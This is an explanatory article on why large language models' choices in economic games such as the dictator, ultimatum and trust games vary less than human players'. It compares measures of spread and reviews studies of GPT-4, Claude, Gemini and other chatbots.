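# Why chatbots' choices in economic games vary less than people's, and whether that shows strong optimization

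## The games, the human data and how a chatbot is made to play

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text by predicting it piece by piece. Researchers now have these models play the short money games that economists use to study fairness, trust and cooperation in people. The models' choices usually vary much less than people's. In the dictator game, one player divides $100 with a stranger who has no say. For *A Turing Test*, Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023) ran this game in thirty separate sessions with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. GPT-4 gave away exactly $50 in every session that produced a usable answer. People who played the same game online gave anything from nothing to the full $100. In *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026) found that the choices of the later GPT-4.1 also generally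 fell on one or two amounts.

The narrow range of choices could come from the software that draws the answers, the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, the single role of helpful assistant, a learned norm of equal splitting, or recall of published answers. Strong optimization could also produce it, because a system that pursues a goal hard will repeatedly pick the best action for that goal. But a program that always prints "50" would give the same answers, so identical choices alone don't show strong optimization.

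### The six games

The amounts below come from the versions that Mei and colleagues used, which gave people and models the same instructions.

In the dictator game, keeping all $100 earns the dictator the most. The recipient cannot refuse or retaliate, so a gift reflects what the dictator wants rather than fear of a response. The largest summary of how people play is Engel's *Dictator games* (2011), a meta-analysis (a pooled statistical review) of 616 experiments, in which dictators gave away 28.3% of the money on average. In *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2024) compared that figure with the average from 94 experimental conditions they had collected, which was 30.6%.

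Few dictators give 30%, however. In the 41 studies for which Capraro and colleagues had the full distribution, 34.7% of people gave nothing, 25.9% gave half and 8.5% gave everything. About three in ten gave some other amount. Giving also depends on how the instructions are worded. In six versions of an all-or-nothing dictator game that differed only in the verb describing the action, the share of people who acted altruistically ranged from 5% (with "boost") to 29% (with "steal"). Zhang and Ortmann re-analysed Engel's data in 2014 and found the results robust. The one important exception was that people give less when the rules also let the dictator take money from the recipient.

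The ultimatum game adds a veto. A proposer offers a split of $100, and if the responder rejects it, both get nothing. When experimenters ask responders for the lowest offer they would take, fewer than a fifth name a figure as low as $1. Responders who cared only about money would accept $1, since the alternative is nothing, and a proposer who knew this would offer no more.

Mei and colleagues matched offers with randomly drawn human responders and calculated that a $50 offer earns the proposer $45.98 on average, which implies that about 92% of people accept it. Human proposers, whose offers varied more, averaged $33.51. An equal split is therefore the fairest offer and also close to the most profitable one against real people, so we can't tell from the offer alone whether a proposer is fair-minded or is greedy and well informed.

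In the trust game, an investor holds $100 and passes any part of it to a banker. The experimenter triples that amount, and the banker decides how much of the tripled sum to send back. A banker who wants only money returns nothing, so an investor who expects this invests nothing. People do invest, though they tend towards the extremes, and one distinct group invests the entire $100. Mei and colleagues calculate that a human investor paired with human bankers ends up with $111.33 on average, compared with a guaranteed $100 for investing nothing.

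In the public goods game, four players start with $20 each and choose how much to contribute to a common project. Each player then receives half of the total contributed, so a contributed dollar returns 50 cents to its giver and $2 to the group as a whole. Players maximize their own money by contributing nothing, whatever the others do. But if all four contribute nothing, they finish with $20 each instead of the $40 each they would have had by contributing everything. Most people contribute some of their money, typically a little under half.

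The bomb risk game has one player and measures attitudes to risk. One of 100 boxes hides a bomb. The player chooses how many boxes to open, earns a point for each, and loses all the points if the bomb is among them. A player who opens *k* boxes avoids the bomb with probability (100 − *k*)/100, so the expected score is *k*(100 − *k*)/100, which peaks at 25 points when *k* is 50. Fifty is also the most common human choice, but people vary widely around it, and a distinct group opens only one box.

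Finally, in the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $400, and if both defect, each gets $300. If only one defects, the defector gets $700 and the other gets nothing. Defecting therefore pays more whatever the other player does ($700 rather than $400 if the other cooperates, $300 rather than $0 if the other defects). Mei and colleagues' version runs for five rounds, which gives players some room to reward and punish each other. By the textbook argument, they should still defect in every round, because nobody has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so nobody has one in the round before, and so on back to the start. Yet 45.1% of people cooperate in the first round.

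Jackson and colleagues give the following figures for human players in the other games. The standard deviation measures how far choices typically lie from the mean.

| Role and choice | Best for one's own money | Human mean | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator: gift out of $100 | $0 | $25.7 | $25 | $21.7 |
| Ultimatum proposer: offer out of $100 | Smallest possible offer in theory; near $50 against real people | $44.1 | $49 | $20.0 |
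| Ultimatum responder: lowest acceptable offer | $1 | $34.9 | $40 | $20.3 |
| Trust investor: investment out of $100 | $0 if the banker is selfish | $42.0 | $30 | $36.1 |
| Trust banker: return out of $150, after a $50 investment | $0 | $59.4 | $54.5 | $39.5 |
| Public goods: contribution out of $20 | $0 | $8.9 | $9 | $5.8 |
| Bomb risk: boxes opened out of 100 | 50, for the highest expected score | 45.4 | 49 | 24.7 |

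### The human players

All the figures in the table come from MobLab, an online platform where instructors run economic games with their classes. Several studies of chatbots use its records as their human sample. Mei and colleagues analysed an extract covering 88,595 players in 59 countries and 15,236 game sessions between 2015 and 2023.

The sample is broad but uneven. Most players are college or high school students, and Mei and colleagues count 8,687 sessions from the United States, about 57% of the total, with far fewer from Canada and Poland. The people in these comparisons are therefore mostly students in economics classes, and Mei and colleagues call for a wider reference population.

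Another weakness of the human data is that many of these players earned no money for their choices, although some instructors tie grades to results. Economists usually prefer paid decisions because being generous with imaginary money costs the player nothing. Jackson and colleagues answer that earlier work on the platform found behaviour broadly consistent with laboratory experiments. The dictator game figures give that answer some support. The average gift was 25.7% on MobLab and 28.3% in Engel's meta-analysis, so the classroom players look, if anything, slightly less generous than participants elsewhere. For the other five games, the human pattern described here is based on MobLab alone.

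The data also record differences among people far better than changes within one person. In Jackson and colleagues' extract of 78,657 players, each player contributes at most one choice per game role, and 55,022 appear in only one role. The two research teams overlap with MobLab. Walter Yuan, a co-author of both papers, is its chief executive, and Matthew Jackson and Qiaozhu Mei are unpaid advisers with ownership stakes.

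### How a model plays

A language model plays a game by responding to a prompt, a text in which the researcher explains the rules and asks for a decision. In their dictator game, Mei and colleagues tell the model that it must divide $100 with another player and ask for one specific amount in square brackets, so that a simple program can pick out the number. A separate standing instruction, the system prompt, comes before this prompt. In both Mei and colleagues' games and Jackson and colleagues', the default system prompt was "You are a helpful assistant."

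To measure how much the answers vary, researchers repeat the question, each time in a new session that contains nothing from the earlier ones. Mei and colleagues collected 30 answers for most roles, 80 for the bomb game and 90 for the prisoner's dilemma. The sessions have to be separate because earlier play changes later play. When GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 played the banker and then the investor in one session, both invested more than they did without having played the banker first.

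In the dictator, ultimatum and trust games, 1.33% of GPT-4's replies and 12.67% of GPT-3.5's contained no valid choice, and Mei and colleagues left those replies out. The chatbots' payoffs were fictitious. That would be a serious mismatch with a paid laboratory experiment, but it is a smaller one with MobLab, where much of the human play was also unpaid.

The variation between sessions comes from the way the software picks words. A model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token it knows. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and the process repeats. (A setting called temperature can sharpen or flatten the probabilities before the draw; Mei and colleagues left it at the default value of 1.)

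Suppose a model has written the opening bracket and the dollar sign, and gives "50" a probability of 0.9 and "40" a probability of 0.1. Over many fresh sessions, about nine answers in ten will be $50. If the probability of "50" is 0.999 instead, the chance that thirty sessions all end in $50 is 0.999 to the power of 30, or about 97%. But a model that chose $50 with a probability of only 0.905 would still give it thirty times in a row about one time in twenty, so GPT-4's thirty identical answers show that $50 was very likely in each session, not that it was certain.

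The number a chatbot gives also depends on the text before it. Chatbots often write a sentence or two before giving an amount, and Mei and colleagues noticed "fair", "equal" and "equally" among the words that stood out in GPT-4's dictator answers. After a sentence about fairness, $50 is the natural continuation. The spread of amounts across sessions therefore reflects all the preambles the model might have written, and it can be narrow because the model nearly always starts the same way.

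### From base model to chat-tuned model

The probabilities come from training, which for a chatbot has two broad stages. In the first, developers train the model on a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, to predict each token from the ones before. The result is a base model, which is trained only to continue text. Given the instructions for a dictator game, a base model may continue with an amount, further instructions or a page of answers from imaginary participants, because documents of all these kinds exist.

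Developers then train the base model further to make it answer requests. They show it examples of good responses, and human raters rank its outputs from best to worst. A procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses these rankings to make the model more likely to give the kinds of answer raters prefer. The result is a chat-tuned model, such as the public version of GPT-4. The tuning changes the token probabilities from which the software draws a gift or an offer, so it can change how a model plays even if no one involved had economic games in mind.

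Mei and colleagues knew of no evidence that OpenAI had tuned either model to behave in a particular way in these games. They point out that training a model to predict text and please raters does not give it a defined objective for dividing $100. They therefore had to infer the models' objectives, if they had any, from the choices alone.

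## What counts as narrow: measures of spread and the right human comparison

A model's choices are narrow if, by a stated measure of spread (how widely choices vary), they vary less than those of a stated human group. The measure matters because which of two players varies more can depend on which common measure is used. The group matters too, because a crowd of people who each choose once is an odd comparison for one model that answers fifty times.

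The measures are easy to check by hand with an invented group of ten dictators, who each divide $100. Three give nothing, two give $25, four give $50 and one gives $100. The average gift is $35, and the mode (the most frequent choice) is $50. The comparison is a model that gives $50 every time.

### Variance and entropy

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Three of the ten dictators give nothing, which is $35 below the mean, so each has a squared distance of 1,225. The ten squared distances add up to 9,000, so the variance is 900, compared with zero for the model. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, or $30 for the dictators.

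Entropy ignores how far apart the amounts are and measures how hard a choice is to predict. If *p* is the share of players who choose an option, the entropy in bits is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all the options. A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit. The ten dictators' choices have an entropy of 1.85 bits, close to the 2 bits they would have if they were split evenly over the four amounts. The entropy of the model's choices is again zero.

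For other players, standard deviation and entropy can give opposite rankings. Someone who flips a coin to choose between $0 and $100 has a standard deviation of $50, the largest possible in this game, but an entropy of only one bit. That player's choices vary more than the ten dictators' by standard deviation but less by entropy.

Matching the human mean and standard deviation isn't enough either. A player who flips a coin between $5 and $65 has a mean of $35 and a standard deviation of $30, the same as the ten dictators, but none of the ten gives either amount. The number of peaks also matters. The ten dictators have two clear peaks, at $0 and $50, and a model that reproduces only the $50 peak leaves out the selfish players.

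### Distance from the human choices

The Wasserstein-1 distance is the average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. To match the ten dictators, 30% of the constant $50 model's probability must move down to $0, 20% down to $25 and 10% up to $100, while the other 40% stays at $50. The average move is 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 25 + 0.1 × 50, or $25. In *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026) divide this distance by the width of the range, which lets them average over games with different maximum amounts. Here that gives 25%.

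A model that always gives $25 is also $25 away from the group. The same is true of a model that always gives any other amount between $25 and $50, because every amount in that range is a median of the ten gifts, and no fixed gift can get closer. The player who flips a coin between $0 and $100 is $25 away as well, although that player's gifts vary far more than the humans' do. A large Wasserstein-1 distance can come from too little spread, too much spread or a misplaced centre, so we have to measure the spread separately to know which.

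Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two distributions option by option. If *p* is the share of people who choose an option and *q* is the model's share, the divergence is the sum of *p* log₂(*p*/*q*) over all options. It is infinite if the model never makes a choice that some person makes, as is usual with a narrow model. Saxena and colleagues avoid this by mixing 1% of a uniform distribution into every distribution.

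With that adjustment, and counting only the four amounts in the example, the constant $50 model scores 3.4 bits and the constant $25 model 5.1 bits. These scores depend largely on the adjustment. Mixing in 0.1% instead of 1% raises the first score from 3.4 to 5.3 bits. KL divergence is therefore useful for ranking models under one fixed adjustment, but a score means little by itself. It also doesn't depend on how far apart the amounts are. A model that always gave $49 would score as badly as one that always gave $99, because none of the ten dictators gives either amount.

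### Why the "Turing test" rewards narrowness

Mei and colleagues based their headline comparison on a different idea. They drew one choice at random from a chatbot and one from the human players, then checked which of the two was more common among humans. The share of these contests that a model wins is its typicality win rate. Mei and colleagues estimated it from 10,000 random draws, while Saxena and colleagues calculate it exactly:

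*W* = the sum over all options *k* of *q*ₖ × (the share of people who chose an option less common than *k*),

where *q*ₖ is the share of the model's answers that fall on option *k*.

In the ten-dictator group, $50 is the most common gift, so the constant $50 model beats the 60% of people who gave something else and ties with the other 40%. A person drawn at random from the group beats only 35% of opponents on average. That person gives $50 with probability 0.4 and beats 60% of opponents, gives $0 with probability 0.3 and beats 30%, gives $25 with probability 0.2 and beats 10%, or gives $100 with probability 0.1 and beats nobody, which adds up to 0.24 + 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.35.

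| Player | Mean gift | Standard deviation | Entropy (bits) | Wasserstein-1 distance from the group | Typicality win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the ten dictators, drawn at random | $35 | $30 | 1.85 | $0 | 35% |
| Always gives $50 | $50 | $0 | 0 | $25 | 60% |
| Always gives $25 | $25 | $0 | 0 | $25 | 10% |
| Coin flip between $0 and $100 | $50 | $50 | 1 | $25 | 15% |
| Coin flip between $5 and $65 | $35 | $30 | 1 | $15 | 0% |

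So a model can look "more human than humans" by always repeating the most common human answer. The benchmark in the real data is similar to the one here. When Mei and colleagues matched humans against humans, each side won 39.5% of the time and the rest were ties. A model that wins more than 39.5% of the time has made typical choices, but it may still have missed most of the ways people play.

Mei and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a footnote. Their imagined judge knows how people play but not how the chatbot plays. A judge who knew both could work out which player was more likely to be the machine, and the constant model would do badly. In the example, the model always gives $50, so any other gift must come from a human. This judge therefore identifies the model whenever the human gives something else (60% of the time) and has to guess when both give $50.

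The win rate is also sensitive to small changes in the data. If one of the four dictators who gave $50 had given nothing instead, the most common gift would be $0. The constant $50 model's win rate would fall from 60% to 30%, while its Wasserstein-1 distance would rise only from $25 to $30. Saxena and colleagues found the same pattern in a household spending survey, where resampling the respondents changed win rates much more than it changed KL divergences. A high win rate shows only that a choice is common, not how well it serves any goal, so it can't measure how strongly a player is optimizing.

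### Thirty answers, fifty answers and ten bins

Researchers estimate a model's spread from fairly few answers. Mei and colleagues used 30 for most roles. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?*, collected 50 valid answers for each model and game, and Saxena and colleagues ran each game 50 times.

A model that answers $50 thirty times in a row, as GPT-4 did, could still depart from $50 in up to 9.5% of sessions. If those rare answers were as far from $50 as the game allows, the model's true standard deviation would be about $15, even though the sample's is zero. With fifty identical answers, the limits fall to 5.8% of sessions and a standard deviation of about $12. Both standard deviations are well below the $21.7 that Jackson and colleagues report for human dictators on MobLab, so thirty identical answers are enough to show that a model's choices vary less than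 those players' choices.

Random sampling also puts some distance between a sample and the distribution it came from. Thirty gifts drawn at random from the ten-dictator distribution would lie about $6 from it on average, and fifty would lie about $4 from it. Sampling noise could therefore explain all of a $5 gap, but a $25 gap is far too large to be noise.

Sorting answers into bins causes a different problem. Saxena and colleagues compared chatbots with decision models, which assign a probability to each option on a supplied list instead of writing text. Because the decision models couldn't name arbitrary amounts, the researchers sorted all answers into ten equal bins, such as $0–9 and $10–19. A model that varied between $50 and $59 would then appear to give the same answer every time, while gifts of $49 and $50 would fall into separate bins. Ten bins also cap entropy at 3.3 bits, compared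 with 6.7 bits for the 101 possible whole-dollar gifts.

Grouping answers into bins can change which of two answers wins a typicality contest. Suppose 12% of people give exactly $100, nobody else gives $90 or more, and 2% give each whole-dollar amount from $20 to $29. A gift of $100 is more typical than one of $25 if we compare exact amounts, but $25 wins if we compare bins, because 20% of people give $20 to $29 and only 12% give $90 to $100. A win rate from binned answers therefore can't be compared directly with one from exact amounts.

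### One model against many people

A more basic objection is that the two samples show different kinds of variation. A human distribution usually holds one choice each from many people, so it shows between-person variation. Repeated sessions with one chatbot show something closer to within-person variation, the changes in one player's choices when facing the same decision again. Mei and colleagues themselves write that the difference between the two distributions "is not informative" for this reason, and suggest that a chatbot may vary about as much as a single person would if asked repeatedly.

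The law of total variance makes the objection exact:

total variance = average variance within each person + variance of people's personal averages.

A single round of play can't show how much of the ten dictators' total variance of 900 lies between people and how much lies within each person. If each dictator would give the same amount every day, all 900 lies between people, and a model that always gives $50 is as steady as any one of them. If instead all ten have the same habits, and on any day each is 30% likely to give nothing, 20% likely to give $25, and so on, all 900 lies within each person, and the model is far steadier than any of them.

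To tell these accounts apart, researchers need to have the same people play again. If the group's spread is about the same in both rounds, the correlation between people's first and second choices estimates the share of the variance that comes from differences between people. The rest is variation within each person.

### How much one person's choices change

In *Second-to-Fourth Digit Ratio Has a Non-Monotonic Impact on Altruism*, Brañas-Garza, Kovářík and Neyse (2013) mainly studied whether finger length predicts generosity, but they ran the dictator game twice with the same economics students at the University of Granada. Each student divided €5 with another participant in October 2010, and 129 of them did so again the following May. The correlation between the two gifts was 0.327, so about a third of the variance was between people and two-thirds was within them, setting aside the fall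 in the average gift from 32.4% to 17.8%.

The standard deviation across students was €0.99 in the first round and €0.97 in the second. If the repeat players varied as much as the whole class, a typical student's own gifts had a standard deviation of about €0.80, or 16% of the stake, equivalent to $16 of a $100 stake. GPT-4's gifts did not vary at all across Mei and colleagues' sessions.

Some of that change, however, may reflect the new friends that first-year students make in seven months, or a year of economics lectures. In *The dynamics of behavior in modified dictator games*, Brosig-Koch, Riechmann and Weimann (2017) tested 35 dictators three times, four weeks apart, with new recipients each time and no feedback about anyone's choices. In one set of games, both players started with 500 laboratory cents and the dictator could take any amount of the recipient's share. The average amount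 taken rose from 302 cents to 425 and then to 496.

By the third visit nobody took less than 450 cents on average, so people's choices had become narrow too, at the selfish end. The wide human distributions in the chatbot studies may therefore partly reflect people being new to the game. Brosig-Koch and colleagues suggest that the dictators gradually stopped trying to please the experimenter, or that early generosity made them feel entitled to be selfish later. Such a drift differs from random variation around a settled habit, and a chatbot that starts each session with no memory can't drift in this way.

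In another set of games, the players started out equal and the dictator could only give, and 23 of the 35 people gave nothing in every game on every visit. So choosing the same thing every time is well within the range of ordinary human behaviour.

People are also fairly consistent within one sitting. *Supplemental Appendix for Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2025) describes an experiment by Andreoni and Miller in which 176 students each made between 8 and 11 dictator-game choices at different prices of giving. For more than 98% of the students, a stable set of preferences could explain all of that student's choices. Most of the instability in a person's choices seems to appear between visits.

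The most detailed repeated data on the trust game come from *Variability in repeated economic games* (Safra, Lettinga and colleagues, 2022), which analysed 154 people who played 16 trust games in each of ten sessions over about three weeks. The between-person share of the variance (the intraclass correlation) was only 0.11, which would leave 89% within people.

I would not rely heavily on the exact figure. Players rated how much they wanted to play with each partner from 1 to 9, rather than choosing an amount to invest, and they knew the partners were computer programs. The formula printed in the paper also uses π² for the within-person variance, whereas the usual formula for this type of model uses π²/3. If Safra and colleagues used the printed formula, the usual one would give about 0.27, and most of the variance would still be within people. They also mention an earlier study that found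 trust decisions stable over a year, but it had only 22 participants.

Cooperation looks steadier. In *Temporal stability and psychological foundations of cooperation preferences*, Volk, Thöni and Ruigrok repeatedly measured the same people's willingness to contribute in public goods games over five months. The group as a whole barely changed. Individuals changed more, but their earlier preferences still predicted their later behaviour fairly accurately. *Social preferences are stable over long periods of time* (2014) reports that contributions by the same rural Vietnamese sample were strongly and positively correlated across four points between 2005 and 2011, including real gifts of money and labour for a bridge. *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* also finds cooperation stable across settings and over time, among more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States.

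These findings conflict less than they seem to. Even a correlation of 0.5, which most psychologists would call strong, leaves half the variance within people. If the ten dictators were as changeable as the Granada students, about 600 of their 900 units of variance would be within-person, and each dictator's own choices would have a standard deviation of about $25. At a correlation of 0.7, it would still be about $16. So Mei and colleagues' objection is correct in principle, but on present evidence it doesn't account for a standard deviation near zero. A model that always gives $50 varies less than a crowd, and probably also less than most individuals who return to the dictator game after weeks or months.

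We can say only "probably" because no experiment has made the exact comparison. A chatbot starts every session in the same state, while a person returns in a different mood and with some memory of the last session. These changes could make people's choices vary more than they would if people could be reset, but memory could also make them vary less if people try to repeat their earlier choices.

### When the crowd is the right comparison

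One person's repeated choices are the right benchmark for judging whether a single agent behaves oddly. But one chatbot serves millions of users. If a million people ask the same model how to divide money, they may all get the same answer, whereas on their own they would have divided it in many ways. That loss of variety is no smaller if one person's repeated choices vary as little as the model's.

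Comparing models with a whole population also matters to researchers who use them as stand-ins for human subjects. Xie and colleagues use the win rate to test whether a chatbot could pass for one person, and the distance between distributions to test whether a set of its answers could represent a population. Saxena and colleagues care about representing a population because differences among people help determine how economies and social groups behave.

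Suppose a government wanted to predict the effect of requiring every dictator to give at least $10. Among the ten dictators, the three who gave nothing would now give $10 each, raising total giving from $350 to $380. Ten copies of the constant $50 model would predict no change, and so would ten copies of a model that always gave $35, even though $35 is the human average. Saxena and colleagues found a similar difference in a job-choice experiment, where people moved gradually towards the better-paid job as the wage gap grew, while chatbots tended to switch all at once.

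One could also treat each model as one player and compare the differences among models with the differences among people. Xie and colleagues tested 17 versions of chatbots from five developers, which is enough for a first comparison. But 17 is a small population, and several were successive versions of the same product.

Researchers also have to say which people they are comparing the model with. Fehr and Charness report that a representative sample of Americans gave away 39% in simple dictator games, while undergraduates at Caltech, a science university, gave 14%. In Norway, a representative sample gave about 41%, male students 22.6% and female students 32.2%. The mix of players changes as well as the average. In experiments that estimated how much weight each person puts on someone else's payoff, about 40% of Berkeley students were close to purely selfish and 8% weighted both payoffs about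 equally. Among American adults under 40, the figures were 16% and 37%. A model that always splits equally would therefore resemble a much larger share of the general public than of Berkeley students, and most of the human players in the chatbot studies are students.

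## What the experiments found

In most of the games that researchers ran between 2023 and November 2026, chatbots' choices varied less than people's. The difference was greatest for dictators, ultimatum proposers and trust investors, roles in which many models always or nearly always chose half the money. It was smallest, and may sometimes have been absent, for ultimatum responders and in the bomb risk game and the prisoner's dilemma. Models also differed from one another. Several each chose amounts within a narrow range, but the range varied by model.

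### GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in 2023

Mei and colleagues tested two models that OpenAI has long since replaced, but later studies reuse their games, prompts and human data. GPT-4 gave $50 every time as dictator and offered $50 every time as ultimatum proposer. Its answers varied in the other roles.

The chatbots' choices varied most clearly when GPT-4 was the ultimatum responder. The lowest offer it would accept was most often $1, the purely selfish answer, but there was a second peak at $50. If all the answers had been $1 or $50, with at least 22% in the smaller group, their standard deviation would have exceeded the $20.3 found among human responders. GPT-4's answers may therefore not have been narrow by standard deviation, but they probably were by entropy, because two amounts can yield at most one bit.

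In the first round of the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 cooperated in 91.7% of sessions and GPT-3.5 in 76.7%, compared with 45.1% of people. The entropy of these choices was 0.41 bits for GPT-4, 0.78 for GPT-3.5 and 0.99 for people, who split almost evenly between cooperating and defecting.

GPT-3.5's choices varied more than GPT-4's in most games, and they usually clustered around a single peak. GPT-3.5 also scored as less human on the typicality win rate, which is higher when a model repeats a common answer. It won 30.0% of its contests on average, compared with 45.2% for GPT-4 and a human benchmark of 39.5%.

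Many people kept everything as dictator, returned nothing as banker or contributed nothing to the public good, but neither chatbot ever did. We can use the dictator contests to work out how many people kept everything. GPT-4 always gave $50, which won 45.6% of the contests, tied 20.6% and lost 33.9%. A tie normally means that the person also gave $50. A loss means that the person gave an amount more common than $50. There can be only one such amount, because two would together account for more than 41% of people, which exceeds the share of losses. About a third of the human dictators therefore gave the same amount, almost certainly nothing. GPT-4 never made this choice, the most common one among people, and still beat the human benchmark.

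The spread of choices also depended on earlier rounds. In the bomb risk game, both chatbots usually opened 50 boxes at first. After the bomb went off, GPT-3.5 tended to open fewer. GPT-4's most common choice stayed at 50, but its choices varied more than before, even though each round was independent of the last.

### Seventeen chatbots in 2024

The narrow range of GPT-4's choices could have been specific to OpenAI's model. In December 2024, Xie and colleagues published results for 17 chatbot versions from OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Mistral, as they stood at the end of July that year. These models are also out of date, but the study is still the most detailed comparison of developers, versions and sizes on the games described here. The table compares its results for the five leading models with those for GPT-4 in 2023.

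| Role | GPT-4 (Mei and colleagues) | Five leading chatbots of 2024 (Xie and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator | $50 every time | Mostly $50 |
| Ultimatum proposer | $50 every time | Mostly $50, but Gemini 1.5 Pro often offered $90–99 |
| Ultimatum responder | Peaks at $1 and $50 | Llama 3.1 405B demanded $50 |
| Trust investor | Usually half | Mostly $50 |
| Trust banker | Returned more than people on average | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to return $100 of $150 |
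| Public goods | Contributed more than people on average | Mostly $10 of $20 |
| Bomb risk | Mostly 50 boxes | Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2 mostly 50; GPT-4o averaged 14 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 35; Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell on both sides of 50 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, first round | Cooperated in 92% of sessions | Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large 2 always cooperated; GPT-4o did so in 94% of sessions and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 60% |

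In dollar terms, the gap in variation between people and chatbots is probably largest for the investor in the trust game. Human investments had a standard deviation of $36.1, the largest for any choice out of $100, while the chatbots mostly invested $50. The two highest chatbot averages were $53.20 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $51.20 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Three results don't fit the general pattern. One is from the bomb risk game, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet opened fewer than 50 boxes in 44% of sessions and more than 50 in 46%. It opened exactly 50, the usual answer of both Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2, in only about 10%. Claude therefore didn't have a single fixed answer. But these percentages don't show how far its choices were from 50, so their spread could still have been well below the human standard deviation of 24.7 boxes.

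Gemini 1.5 Pro produced the other two. It cooperated 60% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, more often than people did, but its choices were about as hard to predict, with an entropy of 0.97 bits compared with people's 0.99.

As ultimatum proposer, Gemini 1.5 Pro often offered $90 to $99 of the $100, leaving itself $1 to $10, and its typicality win rate in that role was only 11.1%. Xie and colleagues interpret these offers as a sign of altruism, but the same model often split the money equally in the dictator game, where the other player has no veto. The model may instead have sometimes named the amount it would keep, a possibility they don't test. If so, it was offering $1 to $10, close to what a selfish player would offer in theory. Under either explanation, Gemini's answers clustered at an amount that few people choose.

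Xie and colleagues also measured the Wasserstein-1 distance between every pair of players. The distances between the five leading chatbots and people ranged from 20.5 (Mistral Large 2) to 24.0 (GPT-4o). The researchers don't explain how they combined games with different maximum amounts, so the figures are best used to compare one pair of players with another.

Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2, from different companies, were 4.5 apart, much closer to each other than either was to people. Gemini 1.5 Pro was 19.6 to 23.3 from the other four leading models, about as far as it was from people. The most distant pair among all 17 was Gemini 1.5 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 1.0 Pro, at 30.9, which was farther than any chatbot was from the human players.

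Pooling answers from several chatbots would sometimes provide part of the variety that any one of them lacks. In the bomb risk game, the pooled answers of GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama would range from cautious to risk-neutral. Pooling would add much less variety in the dictator game, where nearly all the leading models gave $50.

#### Newer and larger models

Later versions of OpenAI's models mostly made less varied choices. Xie and colleagues found that the January 2024 version of GPT-4 made more concentrated choices than earlier versions in every game except the bomb risk game. Over successive updates, GPT-3.5 made less varied choices as the responder in the ultimatum game, as the banker in the trust game and in the bomb risk game, but its most common choices largely stayed the same.

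Later GPT versions were also further from people than the June 2023 versions. GPT-4's distance from people rose from 20.4 in June 2023 to 25.5 in its January 2024 version, and GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was 24.0 away. GPT-3.5's distance rose from 17.2 to 19.0 between its June 2023 and January 2024 versions. Its June 2023 version was the closest to people of all 17 chatbots, which Xie and colleagues attribute to its relatively diverse choices.

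Smaller models tended to make more varied choices. The version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) varied more than the one with 70 billion, and its distance from people was smaller, at 21.9 compared with 24.5. Among Anthropic's Claude 3 models, the smaller Haiku and Sonnet varied more than Opus, the largest. Haiku was also closer to people than Opus was (21.2 compared with 23.4). But Sonnet, at 27.4, was further from people than any other chatbot in the study, presumably because its choices centred on amounts that fewer people choose.

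### Auctions, stock orders and small gifts

Two later studies found that chatbots' choices varied little in tasks outside the six games. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025), Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha compared GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with people who had played the seller in a second-price auction. The seller sets a reserve price from 0 to 100 before seeing the bids. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid or the reserve, whichever is higher. If every bid is below the reserve, the item goes unsold.

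Forty people had each set 60 reserve prices. The researchers created 40 simulated sellers from each model and gave each seller the age, gender and academic field of a real participant. Each round had one, four, seven or ten bidders.

| Seller | Mean reserve price | Standard deviation | Entropy (bits) | Average profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.3 | 23.2 | 5.08 | 32.8 |
| GPT-4o | 16.1 | 11.7 | 1.43 | 33.0 |
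| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.4 | 8.8 | 2.92 | 34.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.2 | 8.2 | 2.96 | 34.1 |

All three models varied much less than people, despite their 40 different profiles. GPT-4o had the largest standard deviation of the three but by far the lowest entropy, because it used only a few prices and they were far apart. Its prices averaged about 2 with a single bidder and in the twenties with more than four. People kept raising their prices as the number of bidders grew, to nearly 40 with ten.

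Unlike the one-shot games, the auction data show how much each seller's prices varied. In an earlier draft of the paper, Feng and colleagues calculated the entropy of each seller's prices. Only a quarter of people fell below 2 bits, while the simulated sellers rarely exceeded 1.2. Some of the human variation was a systematic response to the number of bidders rather than noise. Still, this evidence counts against the idea that a chatbot varies about as much as one person.

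Feng and colleagues conclude that the models converge on rational, profit-maximizing behaviour. Their own auction results give reason to doubt it. With only one bidder there is no second bid, so the most the seller can earn is the reserve price, and GPT-4o's average reserve of about 2 could bring in no more than about 2 per round. The researchers drew bidders' valuations from one of two distributions. In the less favourable one, a single bidder will pay a price *r* with probability 1 − (*r*/100)^(1/3), so the expected profit is

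*r* × [1 − (*r*/100)^(1/3)],

which peaks at about 10.5 when *r* is about 42. In the more favourable one, the best price is about 63 and earns about 47. GPT-4o's prices were consistent and far too low. Its average profit over all rounds still matched people's because, with several bidders, the second-highest bid usually sets the price and the reserve matters little.

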